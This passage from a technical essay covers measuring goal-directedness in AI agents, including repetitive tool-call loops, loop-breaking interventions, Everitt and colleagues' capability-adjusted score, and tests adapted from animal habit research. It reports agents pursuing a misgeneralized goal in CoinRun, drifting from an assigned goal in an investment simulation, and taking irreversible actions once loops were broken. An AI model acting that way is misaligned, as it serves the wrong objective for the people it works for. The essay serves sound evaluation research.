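| Change to the harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
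| Replace the failed call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Prevent the model from writing a failed call again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Use the description and the ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the attempt had by far the worst result, even though it removed the text the model could copy. Deletion restored the exact text that had led to the mistake, so a model that always picks the most likely continuation will make the same mistake again. This doesn't contradict the low starting probability of 0.06. That figure was for mistakes that Gumaan had planted, and the models were unlikely to make most of those by themselves, but here the model had already made the mistake on its own.

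Gumaan suggests that some randomness in the model's choices would make deletion less harmful, but it may not help enough. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs and sampled eight next actions at each. The model repeated its latest completed call in 3.3% of samples when the call was still on record, and in 48.8% when they had removed it.

The ban stopped exact repeats but not always the underlying behaviour. In one run, the model could no longer repeat a faulty command for writing a file, so it tried the same command with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Counting only exact repeats made the problem in this run look fixed.

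None of the changes that clearly reduced repetition raised the number of tasks solved. The instruction not to repeat raised it from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition could easily have been chance. With so few tasks and only one model, these success rates are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model can stop looping and still fail the task. The model tested wrote ordinary prose when it should have called a tool in 18% of its actions.

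#### Larger models

Within each family Gumaan tested, the effect was weaker in the larger models, mainly because they copied less. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. But this estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

Evidence from larger models is indirect. Qwen3-8B's 3.3% repeat rate suggests that having a call in the transcript does not usually lead a model of that size to repeat it, though those calls had not necessarily failed. In the tests by Woo and colleagues, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters always stopped after an error they couldn't fix, even though they could still see the failed call. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, nearly always kept calling. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the usual transcript, but in only 2% when a note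 describing the failure replaced the failed exchange. So describing the failure, which helped Gumaan's small models, can make another model less likely to stop.

These experiments did not measure corrective gain in any frontier model. But frontier models do loop, and the harness affects how often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate was 2.9 times as high in runs where the harness had summarised the history as in runs with the full history.

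### Forcing the agent to choose something else

If an agent has a usable alternative but repeats a blocked action out of habit, refusing the repeated action should reveal the alternative. Yu and colleagues built a system called LoopRoute, which hands control to a language model for up to two actions when Jev enters a loop. To find out how much of the benefit came from stopping the repetition, they ran two control conditions without the language model. In one, the software replaced the repeated action with the next action in Jev's ranking that Jev had not already used twice in that state. In the other, the software removed the repeated actions from the list and asked Jev again.

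The table gives success rates on household tasks, on finding and retrieving objects with a map, and on following recipes in a text game. Each run allowed 100 actions.

| Condition | Household | Map | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Next action in Jev's ranking | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev asked again without the repeated actions | 82.8% | 62% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes over briefly | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |

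Replacing the repeated action with Jev's next choice turned half of its household failures into successes, along with 23 of its 61 map failures and 12 of its 46 cooking failures. The software gave Jev no new information and no reminder of the goal. In the tasks that then succeeded, Jev had ranked a usable action just below the one it kept repeating, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the original failure that Jev could not identify a usable action.

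That doesn't show Jev ranked the alternative highly because it served the goal. Any change of action might free a stuck agent, as the false reports in the lockbox study by Zenkri and Brock may have done. A useful further control would replace the repeated action with a random permitted one. If Jev's own second choice does much better than the random action, its ranking probably reflects the task.

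On the map tasks, using the next-ranked action reduced excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but 38 of the 100 tasks still failed. With DeepSeek's help, Jev repeated itself more often (282 times) but failed only 3 tasks. Jev's main remaining problem was therefore planning a series of actions that made progress, rather than avoiding repetition.

Breaking loops in the cooking game also led to more irreversible mistakes, such as ruining an ingredient. Jev alone ran out of steps in 43 games and lost 3 through such mistakes. When its next-ranked actions were used to break loops, it ran out of steps in 21 games and lost 13 through such mistakes. Stopping an agent from repeating a harmless action may lead it to do something worse, so loop-breaking tests belong in a sandbox. Stronger helpers could not undo these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it controlled every action but only 83 when it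 shared control with Jev, and all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev.

### Why equal loop rates can hide different abilities

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens after a loop begins. It tests models on a game in which a player must get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. The model has up to 30 steps. At each step, it sees the current page's title, up to 50 links, the target and the pages it has visited. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 steps in easy games, 5 or 6 in medium ones, and 7 or 8 in hard ones.

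The team counted a game as containing a loop if the model visited any page more than once. They defined the recovery rate as the share of these games that the model went on to win.

| Difficulty | Loops | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of games | It won 62% of them |
| Medium | Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped in 73% of games | Kimi won 29% of them and Llama 17% |
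| Hard | Nearly all models looped in more than 80% of games | Most won almost none, and the best model won 12% |

Newer models have since surpassed all of these, but the results still show that the same model can recover from most loops in an easy game and hardly any in a hard one, with the same instructions and the same kind of goal. As in the grid experiments, limited skill is a more likely explanation for the difference than a weaker goal.

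Forgetting the goal is also unlikely to explain these loops, because every prompt included the target. Failing to notice the loops doesn't explain all of them either. The team read 18 games by each of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with loops, the model's written reasoning mentioned the repeated page, but the model often kept alternating between neighbouring pages anyway.

Kimi recovered in about 32 games and Llama in about 19. Kimi may have known more about which pages link to which, been better at changing its plan, or entered its loops earlier, with more steps left. With counts this small, some of the difference may also be chance.

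Another reason is that the definition counts two different behaviours as loops. A player who returns to a page and tries a new link is backtracking, which is often sensible, while one who returns and follows the same link is repeating an action in the same place. In one game, Gemini 3 reached the page for the Parthenon at step 9 and chose Athens, then did the same at step 15. On its third visit, at step 26, it recognised the loop, chose Ephesus instead and won. The page-visit rule counts all three visits as part of one loop, whereas a rule based on state and action would count only the second choice of Athens as a repeat. An evaluator should record both measures and the number of steps left when the first repeat occurs.

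*SciAgentGym* (2026) reports a similar difference in its analysis of 6,617 errors made by models using scientific tools. Even the best models went through bad stretches, but they could recover, while weaker models stayed stuck.

### Four ways to break a loop

An evaluator can combine these methods in one procedure. Suppose again that an agent needs a sales figure, the sales database is down for the day, and the agent keeps calling it. When the detection rule flags the repeated calls, the evaluator copies the run and continues the copies under different conditions.

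| Change | What it supports if the agent then finds the figure |
|---|---|
| Block the repeated call, so that the agent has to choose another action | The agent had a usable alternative, and repetition was hiding it |
| Replace the text of the failed calls with a short description | Copying from the transcript was helping to keep the loop going |
| Make the agent's choice of words more random | The agent sometimes chooses the alternative, but always taking the likeliest option hid it |
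| Repeat the user's request without mentioning the obstacle | The request had lost its influence on the agent's choices |

The evaluator then compares the success rate in each condition with the rate among copies that continue unchanged. Each condition needs many copies because some agents would have escaped the loop by themselves.

**Blocking the action** requires software that makes the agent choose again. Chen and colleagues tried a milder version that refused a repeated call and returned its earlier result. Qwen3-8B's success rate hardly changed, going from 25.1% to 25.3%, and in 71.3% of tasks it still proposed a call it had already made. The block should also cover trivial variations, such as the same call with an extra argument. If an agent that can't repeat itself still doesn't find the figure, the isolated skill tests can help show why.

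**Paraphrasing the history.** The paraphrase should report that the database failed without hinting at what to do next, like the error messages in the salience tests. In Gumaan's probability tests, simply stating that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as describing the error. Deleting the attempt is not a substitute for paraphrasing it. The evaluator should also run the paraphrase in the unsolvable version of the task, because some Llama models stop less reliably when the original exchange is missing.

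**Changing the sampling.** Language models usually have a temperature setting that controls how often they pick something other than the most likely next token. Raising it is the easiest of the four changes to make, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because random choices will sometimes include the right tool. The evaluator can compare how often the agent picks the right tool with how often it picks equally available but useless ones. If the agent picks them all about equally often, its success is mostly luck.

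**Restating the goal** is the change that most directly tests whether the agent has a stable objective, which should keep guiding it without reminders. Before concluding that the agent lacks one, the evaluator should check that the harness did not drop the request when it summarised the history. Some copies should also receive an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place. Gumaan's instruction not to repeat calls may have improved success without reducing repetition, which suggests that an added sentence can help for an unintended reason.

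If none of the changes works, the agent may still be unable to combine the steps of the detour, or it may have no goal that the detour serves.

### Does breaking the loop do the agent's work for it?

One objection to all this is that holding on to a goal includes noticing that the current approach isn't working and trying something else. If the evaluator's software does that part, the agent may succeed because of the software rather than its own persistence.

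The objection is clearly right about some interventions. Yu and colleagues also tested their system with Laya, another fast decision model, which completed none of the household tasks by itself. With DeepSeek taking over at each loop, the pair completed 95.5% of them. But the software called DeepSeek about 16 times per task, compared with fewer than twice when it helped Jev. DeepSeek was given the goal and chose actions to reach it, so the result is very weak evidence that Laya was pursuing any goal.

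From a plain block, the agent learns only that one action is unavailable, and it must find a useful alternative itself. To check whether the goal guides this choice, the evaluator can change the goal and keep the block. Suppose the agent has one tool that holds sales figures and another that holds staff numbers, and the usual database for both is down. If the agent picks the first tool when the user wants sales figures and the second when the user wants staff numbers, the request is guiding its choice. If it picks the same tool both times, it has only replaced one habitual action with another.

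The objection is also right that a success after an intervention should not count as a pass in the main test. An agent that tries another route only when something stops it from repeating itself has a weakness, and in ordinary use there may be nothing to stop it. The evaluator should report the unaided success rate first, then the rate with each intervention and the number of interventions per run. An agent that needs one block and then finishes the task has done much more to pursue the goal than one that needs a new block at every step.

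## Comparing actual success with what the agent's abilities predict

Suppose an agent finds the sales figure in half of its runs after the database fails, with no help from the evaluator. This may be a poor or an excellent result, depending on how well the agent can do each part of the detour. Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score therefore compares the agent's result with a prediction based on separate tests of its skills.

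### The formula

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (predicted − random)

"Actual" is the agent's average result on the full task, and "random" is the average result of choosing blindly. "Predicted" is the average result of an imaginary agent that has the same skills and fully uses them. When the result is either success or failure, this average is the predicted success rate.

For example, suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. A random pair of these blocks is 15 cm tall on average. The agent's skill at measuring blocks predicts a tower of 18 cm, but its towers average 17 cm:

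(17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15) = 0.67

A random tower reaches 15 cm, the agent's abilities predict 18 cm, and the agent's actual tower reached 17 cm. The agent therefore achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that its skill made possible. Dividing 17 by 18 would give 94% and make the agent look nearly perfect, because it would count the 15 cm that a random tower reaches.

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its skills allow, even if that is poorly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A negative score means it did worse than chance, which could happen if it misread the instructions and tried to build the lowest tower. A score above 1 means the evaluator underestimated the agent's skills. This would have happened with the drawers in RoboQuest, because GPT-6 Astra did better with them in the full tasks than in isolation.

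The score is unstable when the prediction is close to chance. If the prediction from the agent's skill had been 17.5 cm instead of 18 cm, the score would have been 0.8. If the agent has no measurable skill, the prediction equals chance and the formula divides by zero, so there is no score. That seems right, since nobody can tell whether such an agent is trying. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raised the problem of the mouse too limited to pursue its cheese, and it acknowledges that this approach could in theory avoid that problem.

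### Measuring blocks and building towers

The main experiment works like the example:

1. The agent receives three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can take any number of readings, each with a random error of typically about 10% of the block's height, and the instructions explain that repeated readings help.
2. In a separate test, the agent only has to find the height of one block. The researchers record how far off its answer is.
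3. A simulation takes the true heights of the blocks from a run of the full task. To each height it adds an error drawn at random from those in the separate test. It picks the two blocks that now look tallest and adds up their true heights.
4. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the predicted result. For the random result, the software picks two blocks blindly.
5. The researchers compare both numbers with the towers that the agent actually built.

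Repeated readings greatly reduce ordering errors. An agent that measures a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With five readings of each block, the error rate falls to about 3%.

Everitt and colleagues made three further tasks in the same way:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive effort | Divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible, knowing the heights | Listing possible arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
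| Plan and execute | Build those towers, although 20% of its actions are replaced at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | The same, plus measuring |

### What the models did

The team tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. The newest were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the scores are out of date. The team left out models that reason at length before answering because they often made up the environment's replies.

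Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall short on the first task and the combined one, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Both scored very high on the plan-and-execute task, even though neither solved it perfectly, because they built towers about as well as their skills predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a given arrangement in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task.

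The drop in readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task is weak evidence of low effort by itself, because an agent looking for the two tallest blocks has little reason to measure the short ones carefully. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower with an average of only 2.5 readings per block. The formula doesn't penalise this strategy because it scores the tower, not the number of readings.

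However, most models also built worse towers than they could have. In a run of the combined task, the same model measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. It had no limit on readings, so this looks more like weak pursuit of the goal. But training may also have taught it to finish quickly, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

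Encouragement brought Gemini 2.0 Flash only part of the way to its predicted result, and the effect was clearest with five blocks. If a sentence in the instructions can change the result, the original shortfall was not entirely due to a fixed lack of skill. The sentence may have made the model want a taller tower, or it may only have signaled that the user valued accuracy over speed.

The team also tried a test that doesn't need a prediction. They asked the agent to stack 15 blocks and made the tower collapse partway. The agent could then stop or start again. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo's tower fell at five blocks and it stopped, citing the strong wind. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks and it rebuilt it to full height.

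Apart from the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more tended to have higher goal-directedness scores. This agreement is encouraging, but trying again is ambiguous here for the same reasons as in a detour test. The models were told that wind had caused the collapse and that they could stop, so a model that stopped may have reasonably concluded that another attempt would fail. A model that started again may have been repeating the only procedure it had.

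### Later evidence

No one seems to have published a repeat of these experiments with newer models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites the measure but compares the model's moves with the best possible ones instead of with a prediction based on its skills.

A repeat of the study would need harder tasks. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, points out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score above 95%, which leaves almost no room to see whether later models do better. Everitt and colleagues say that the best evidence comes from tasks an agent can solve only by using its abilities in full. Detours would need to be demanding too, because even a half-hearted agent will score close to 1 if the alternative tool is obvious and needs to be called only once.

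The nearest recent parallel is *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), in which Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when it had to answer ten difficult science questions together, and smaller open models lost more.

The open models also reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew. With *k* questions, the reasoning per question typically shrank to about *k*^−0.54 of its length for a single question, which is 29% for ten questions. The models rarely ran short of space, since most responses used less than a quarter of what was available. They shortened their reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every question, and performance fell most on the questions that needed long reasoning.

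This closely resembles the behaviour of the models that took fewer readings when measuring was part of a larger task. Li and colleagues attribute it to poor budgeting of reasoning. If they are right, an agent that is fully committed to the result can still score below 1 because it misjudges how much thought a step needs. But the questions were unrelated to each other, so the experiment doesn't show how models divide their effort between steps towards a single goal.

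### Three assumptions behind the prediction

The measure assumes that the agent understands how the skills fit together. The models nearly always did in the block tasks, but they may not in others. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), language models answered questions that combine a commonsense step with a calculation. They did much worse on the whole question than on its parts, and in about three quarters of their failures they could do both steps separately. People without special training solved the whole question about as often as they solved both parts separately.

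Grading errors can exaggerate such gaps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that each model could solve every step but not the whole in 33% to 48% of groups of related mathematics problems. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. Some of the remaining cases were also unfair because the list of steps left out one needed to connect the others. An evaluator who forgets a step of the detour will likewise predict too high a success rate.

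Another assumption is that a small task needs less motivation than the whole task, because an agent that holds back equally on both will score 1. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support this assumption, since otherwise the models would have scored 1 or the length of the conversation would have explained the drop.

To check the effect of length, they led Gemini models through the steps in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block in turn and then the height of the tower. The models generally did better than on the unaided task, although the conversation was at least as long. Length was therefore not the main problem, with some exceptions for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Poor budgeting of effort remains a possible explanation, because asking for each height directs the model's effort to each measurement.

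The simulation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a bad estimate of one block doesn't make a bad estimate of the next more likely. This assumption doesn't fit an agent that sometimes measures every block once and sometimes ten times. The simulation also ignores that taller blocks have larger errors. These simplifications probably matter little with five blocks, but the independence assumption matters much more in a detour, where one error can ruin every later step.

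### Runs that reach the step limit

Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which the model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones. Excluding these runs therefore probably made little difference to the main results, but doing the same in a detour test could change the conclusion.

Suppose an agent finds the sales figure in 40 of 100 runs, gives up in 20, and keeps calling the broken database until it reaches the step limit in the other 40. Its skills predict success in 70% of runs, and random choices almost never succeed. If the evaluator counts every run, the agent succeeds in 40% and scores 0.57. If the evaluator drops the runs that reached the limit, the agent succeeds in 40 of 60, or 67%, and scores 0.95. Dropping the runs in which the agent got stuck makes it appear to use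 nearly all its ability.

Excluding unfinished runs from the skill tests has the opposite effect, because it raises the predicted success and so lowers the score. The evaluator should therefore count unfinished runs as failures in both, and report separately how many there were. Some of these loops may come from copying the transcript, so the evaluator should investigate the low score but keep the runs that produced it.

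Loops can also inflate a score that rewards persistence. The team used the number of readings in the isolated test as another sign of goal-directedness, and found that weaker models sometimes got stuck requesting the same measurement. They reported the median so that a few such runs would not dominate, but a model that loops in most of its runs would still appear highly goal-directed.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that giving agents more computing power before they have to stop changes their measured capability. A detour that looks beyond an agent's ability with a limit of 25 steps may be easy with a limit of 100, so it helps to calculate both the predicted and actual success rates at more than one limit.

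### Predicting success at a detour

For a detour, the simplest prediction multiplies the success rates of the steps:

predicted success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the agent's success rate at one step, given that it has completed the steps before it. Suppose the agent notices the block in 95% of skill tests, finds the alternative in 90%, chooses it in 95%, carries it out in 90% and returns to finish the report in 98%. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 72%. If software that picks tools at random succeeds in 2% of runs and the agent succeeds in 50%, the agent's score is (50 − 2) ÷ (72 − 2), or about 0.69.

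Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this kind of prediction on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran each full task and each step 100 times. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent completed the listed steps in order, the prediction was accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the prediction was too low for seven of them, because the agent could reach the answer in ways not on the list.

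An evaluator running a detour test can easily leave a route out of the prediction, since the test is designed for agents to find other routes. If an agent finds the sales figure in an old email that nobody knew about, its success rate may exceed the prediction. The evaluator should record which route the agent took in each success, test the skills that any new route needs, and recalculate the prediction.

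Højmark and colleagues also started each step from a point the agent had reached by itself in an earlier run. This gives the agent a more realistic history than a tidy state prepared by the evaluator would.

#### When errors are related

Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a 59% chance of all succeeding if their errors are independent. The chance rises to 90% if the same runs fail at every step, and falls to 50% if no two steps fail in the same run. The evaluator can't determine which prediction is right from the five success rates alone.

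*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the first kind of dependence. Suppose a hidden factor, fixed at the start of each run, makes the agent succeed at every step in half of runs and fail at every step in the rest. If a task has two steps, separate tests will show 50% success on each, which predicts 25% for the whole task. The true rate is 50%, so an agent that does what it can will score 2. For a language model, the hidden factor could be whether it happens to adopt a careful plan in its first few sentences.

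Errors can also cause further errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found errors in 3.1% of the reasoning steps that followed a correct step, and 8.9% of those that followed an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early coding agent whose edits succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard problems may explain part of these differences, since an agent is more likely to fail twice in a row on them. But there is also some evidence that having past errors on record makes an agent less accurate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns.

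This matters more in a detour than in most tasks, because a detour always starts with a failure. To see how much, take the two error rates from *The Deterministic Horizon* and apply them to a five-step detour:

| Effect of the first failed call | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| None, as in a skill test with a clean history | 85% |
| More errors in the next step only | 80% |
| More errors in all five steps | 63% |

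If the last row were correct and the evaluator had tested the skills with a clean history, an agent that did its best would score only about 0.73. The evaluator can reduce this problem by including the failed call in the history of every skill test. The correction may be smaller for models that reason before they answer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which such reasoning removed the effect of past errors.

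The prediction also depends on whether the agent can retry a step. With one independent retry at each step, a 90% success rate becomes 99%, and the chance of completing five steps rises from 59% to 95%. The skill tests and the main test therefore need to allow the same retries. What each retry covers also affects the prediction. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of two problems, each of which a model solves half the time. The chance of solving both is 56% if the model gets two attempts at each problem separately, but 44% if it gets two attempts at the pair and must solve both in the same attempt.

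#### When there are few trials

Suppose the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 trials of each skill. The predicted success rate is again 59%, but the uncertainties in the five rates combine, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. If the agent's actual success rate is 45%, its score could be between 0.55 and slightly above 1, which means it could be using little more than half of its ability or all of it.

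With 100 trials of each skill, the plausible range narrows to 51–68% for the prediction and 0.66–0.88 for the score. An evaluator can then conclude that there is a shortfall if they know the actual success rate equally well. With 100 runs of the full detour, a measured rate of 45% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Perfect records need a different calculation. If the agent passes all ten trials of each of five skills, the prediction is 100%, which is too confident. The lower limit for any one skill is about 74%, but multiplying five such limits gives 22%, which is far too cautious because an agent that weak in all five skills would be very unlikely to pass every trial. The chance of passing all 50 trials is the true predicted success raised to the power of ten. If the predicted success were below 74%, the agent would pass them all less than 5% of the time, so 74% is a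 reasonable lower limit for the whole detour. This calculation still assumes that the trials are independent.

#### Measuring the prediction directly

The evaluator can avoid some of these assumptions by leading the agent through the whole detour, as Everitt and colleagues did with the blocks. In a single conversation, the evaluator asks the agent to judge whether the database will recover, list other sources, choose one, get the figure, and finish the report, in that order. The agent works from its own earlier answers, including any mistakes. The share of these guided runs that end with a correct report is another estimate of predicted success.

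Suppose the multiplied rates predict 72% success, guided runs succeed 60% of the time, and the agent alone succeeds 50% of the time. With a random rate of 2%, the agent's score rises from 0.69 to 0.83 when the evaluator replaces the predicted rate with the guided rate. Part of the original shortfall probably came from the way the steps affect each other. The remaining gap could still include a failure to plan, because the evaluator told the agent what to do next in the guided runs. Describing the plan only once, at the start, would help check this.

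## Deciding between inability, weak pursuit, another goal and no stable goal

Suppose an agent passes every control, but its success at the detour still falls well below what its abilities predict. This doesn't prove that it lacks the goal, because the tests may have missed an ability or the agent may be pursuing the goal only weakly. It may also be pursuing another goal or have no stable goal. More trials of the same detour won't separate these explanations, because all four predict failure.

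Instead, the evaluator has to change the goal, or what it costs to reach, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Five changes are useful:

- **Move the goal.** The sales figure is now in a different system, and the instructions say so.
- **Swap the goal.** The user asks for staff numbers instead of sales figures.
- **Remove its value.** The user no longer needs the figure.
- **Raise the cost.** The agent has to do more easy work to get the figure.
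- **Lengthen the run.** The agent has to keep to the goal through many steps and distractions.

The first three work best when every route is open, because the agent then needs only skills it has already demonstrated. If an obstacle usually stops the agent, its behavior reveals little about where it was heading.

| Change | Missing ability | Weak pursuit | Another goal | No stable goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
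| Move the goal | Follows the goal | Follows it if the new place is as easy to reach | Goes wherever its own goal is | Repeats old actions or wanders |
| Swap the goal | Choices match the new request | Same, but less reliably | Little change | Little change, or changes unrelated to the request |
| Remove its value | Stops | Stops | Carries on | Often carries on |
| Raise the cost without adding difficulty | Little change | Success falls as the cost rises | Little change | Little change |
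| Lengthen the run | Fails at the same kind of step | Effort fades | Ends up at the same other outcome | Outcome varies with recent events |

The cases in the last two columns are the hardest to tell apart, because an agent with another goal and an agent with a fixed routine can both ignore the change.

### Moving the goal

The classic experiment on moving a goal used CoinRun, a simple video game where the player runs from left to right, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for reaching the coin, which always lay at the far right during training, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so they were able to play but were pursuing the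 wrong thing.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so the raw success rate can make an agent seem more interested in the coin than it is. In the follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have gained those points just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An evaluator who moves a goal therefore needs to know how often an agent would reach it without trying.

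Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test which goal their agent was pursuing. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran through it all 114 times it got that far. "Move right" therefore describes its goal better than "reach the wall". Yet the part of the software that estimates how good each situation is gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so different parts of one system can point to different goals.

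The agents probably learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the end of the level in training. When the team placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more often. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

An agent that keeps moving right may be pursuing a goal or following a routine. *Place vs. Response Learning* discusses the same question about rats in a plus-shaped maze. A rat that always reaches the food may have learned where the food is or only which way to turn. Starting the rat from the opposite arm separates these possibilities, because they lead to different places. An evaluator can likewise change an agent's starting point or rename a tool it has been using. If the agent finds a new route to the old location, that location is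 probably its goal. If it repeats its old actions and ends up somewhere else, it is probably following a routine.

Langosco and colleagues tried a statistical version of this distinction on a grid. For each path, they compared the hypothesis that an agent was heading for some square with the hypothesis that a program was following fixed rules. A path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was only 7% for a policy that had memorised one path and moved randomly when it started elsewhere. But an agent that wanted to reach the goal and lacked the skill might also move almost randomly and get a similarly low score, so the method can't replace capability controls.

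### Removing the goal's value

Animal researchers often distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by making the outcome worthless, a method called outcome devaluation. If an action depends on the goal, it should stop when the goal loses its value.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, compared 27 mice that had learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some had spent two days on the final training schedule and others seven. Each mouse was tested after 45 minutes of free access to its own flavour, and again after the same access to the other flavour, which filled it up without putting it off the one it had worked for. In each test, it had the lever for ten minutes but got no rewards, so that it couldn't learn anything new. The mice with two days on the final schedule pressed much less after filling up on their own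 flavour than after the other, while those with seven days pressed about as much either way.

A mouse that can't tell chocolate from vanilla would also fail this test, so the team checked that eight other mice could tell them apart. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes another useful control, in which the experimenters offered their rats both foods after the test to confirm that the rats had lost interest in the one they had just eaten.

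Manusky and colleagues also ran a test in which the drink arrived every 20 seconds by itself and each press delayed it. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got less to drink, so their persistence was not a sign that they were pursuing the drink more strongly.

But when the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice responded to the value of the drink again. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews evidence that a habit suppresses goal-directed behaviour without erasing it, and that an unexpected reward or new surroundings can bring it back. An evaluator should therefore repeat a failed devaluation test in a new setting before concluding that the agent has no goal.

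Long practice isn't enough to show that something is a habit, either. Bouton describes rats that could not be sure a reward would come each time. They still responded when the reward lost value, even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, although other procedures can produce habits after about 360 rewards. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* also notes that many studies found no habit after extensive training.

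*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for AI agents. Researchers would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, then make the reward worthless and test both copies without feedback. They would also test whether each copy knows which action earns which outcome, since an agent that doesn't know this can't respond sensibly to the change. The same problem arises with people. In an experiment the paper describes, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy participants did, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome.

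In the sales figure example, the evaluator could ask for both a sales figure and a staff figure, then mention that a colleague has already supplied the sales figure and nobody needs another copy. An agent guided by the user's needs should skip the sales figure but still fetch the staff figure, which plays the same role as the mouse's other flavour. If the agent fetches neither, it may have taken the remark as an instruction to stop work.

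### Raising the cost

The most direct test of weak pursuit is to require more work for the same result. Everitt and colleagues point to a type of test from human psychology that measures motivation by how long people continue when each further reward of the same size takes more work. For an AI agent, the evaluator could require 0, 5, 10 or 20 simple confirmations before the second tool returns the figure. If the success rate falls steadily as the number rises, and recovers when the user explains why the figure matters, the agent is probably pursuing the goal weakly. An agent that can't use the tool should fail about equally often however many confirmations are required.

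Even easy work adds errors, though, so the evaluator should include the same confirmations in a skill test and lower the predicted success accordingly. An agent that gives up on a minor figure after 20 confirmations may have judged correctly that continuing wasn't worth the user's money.

### Long runs and goal drift

Some agents start out pursuing the right goal and gradually depart from it, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. In the hardest tests, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit as a means to that end, then switch back and sell its high-emission stocks.

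GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history. Across the models, failing to sell the old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

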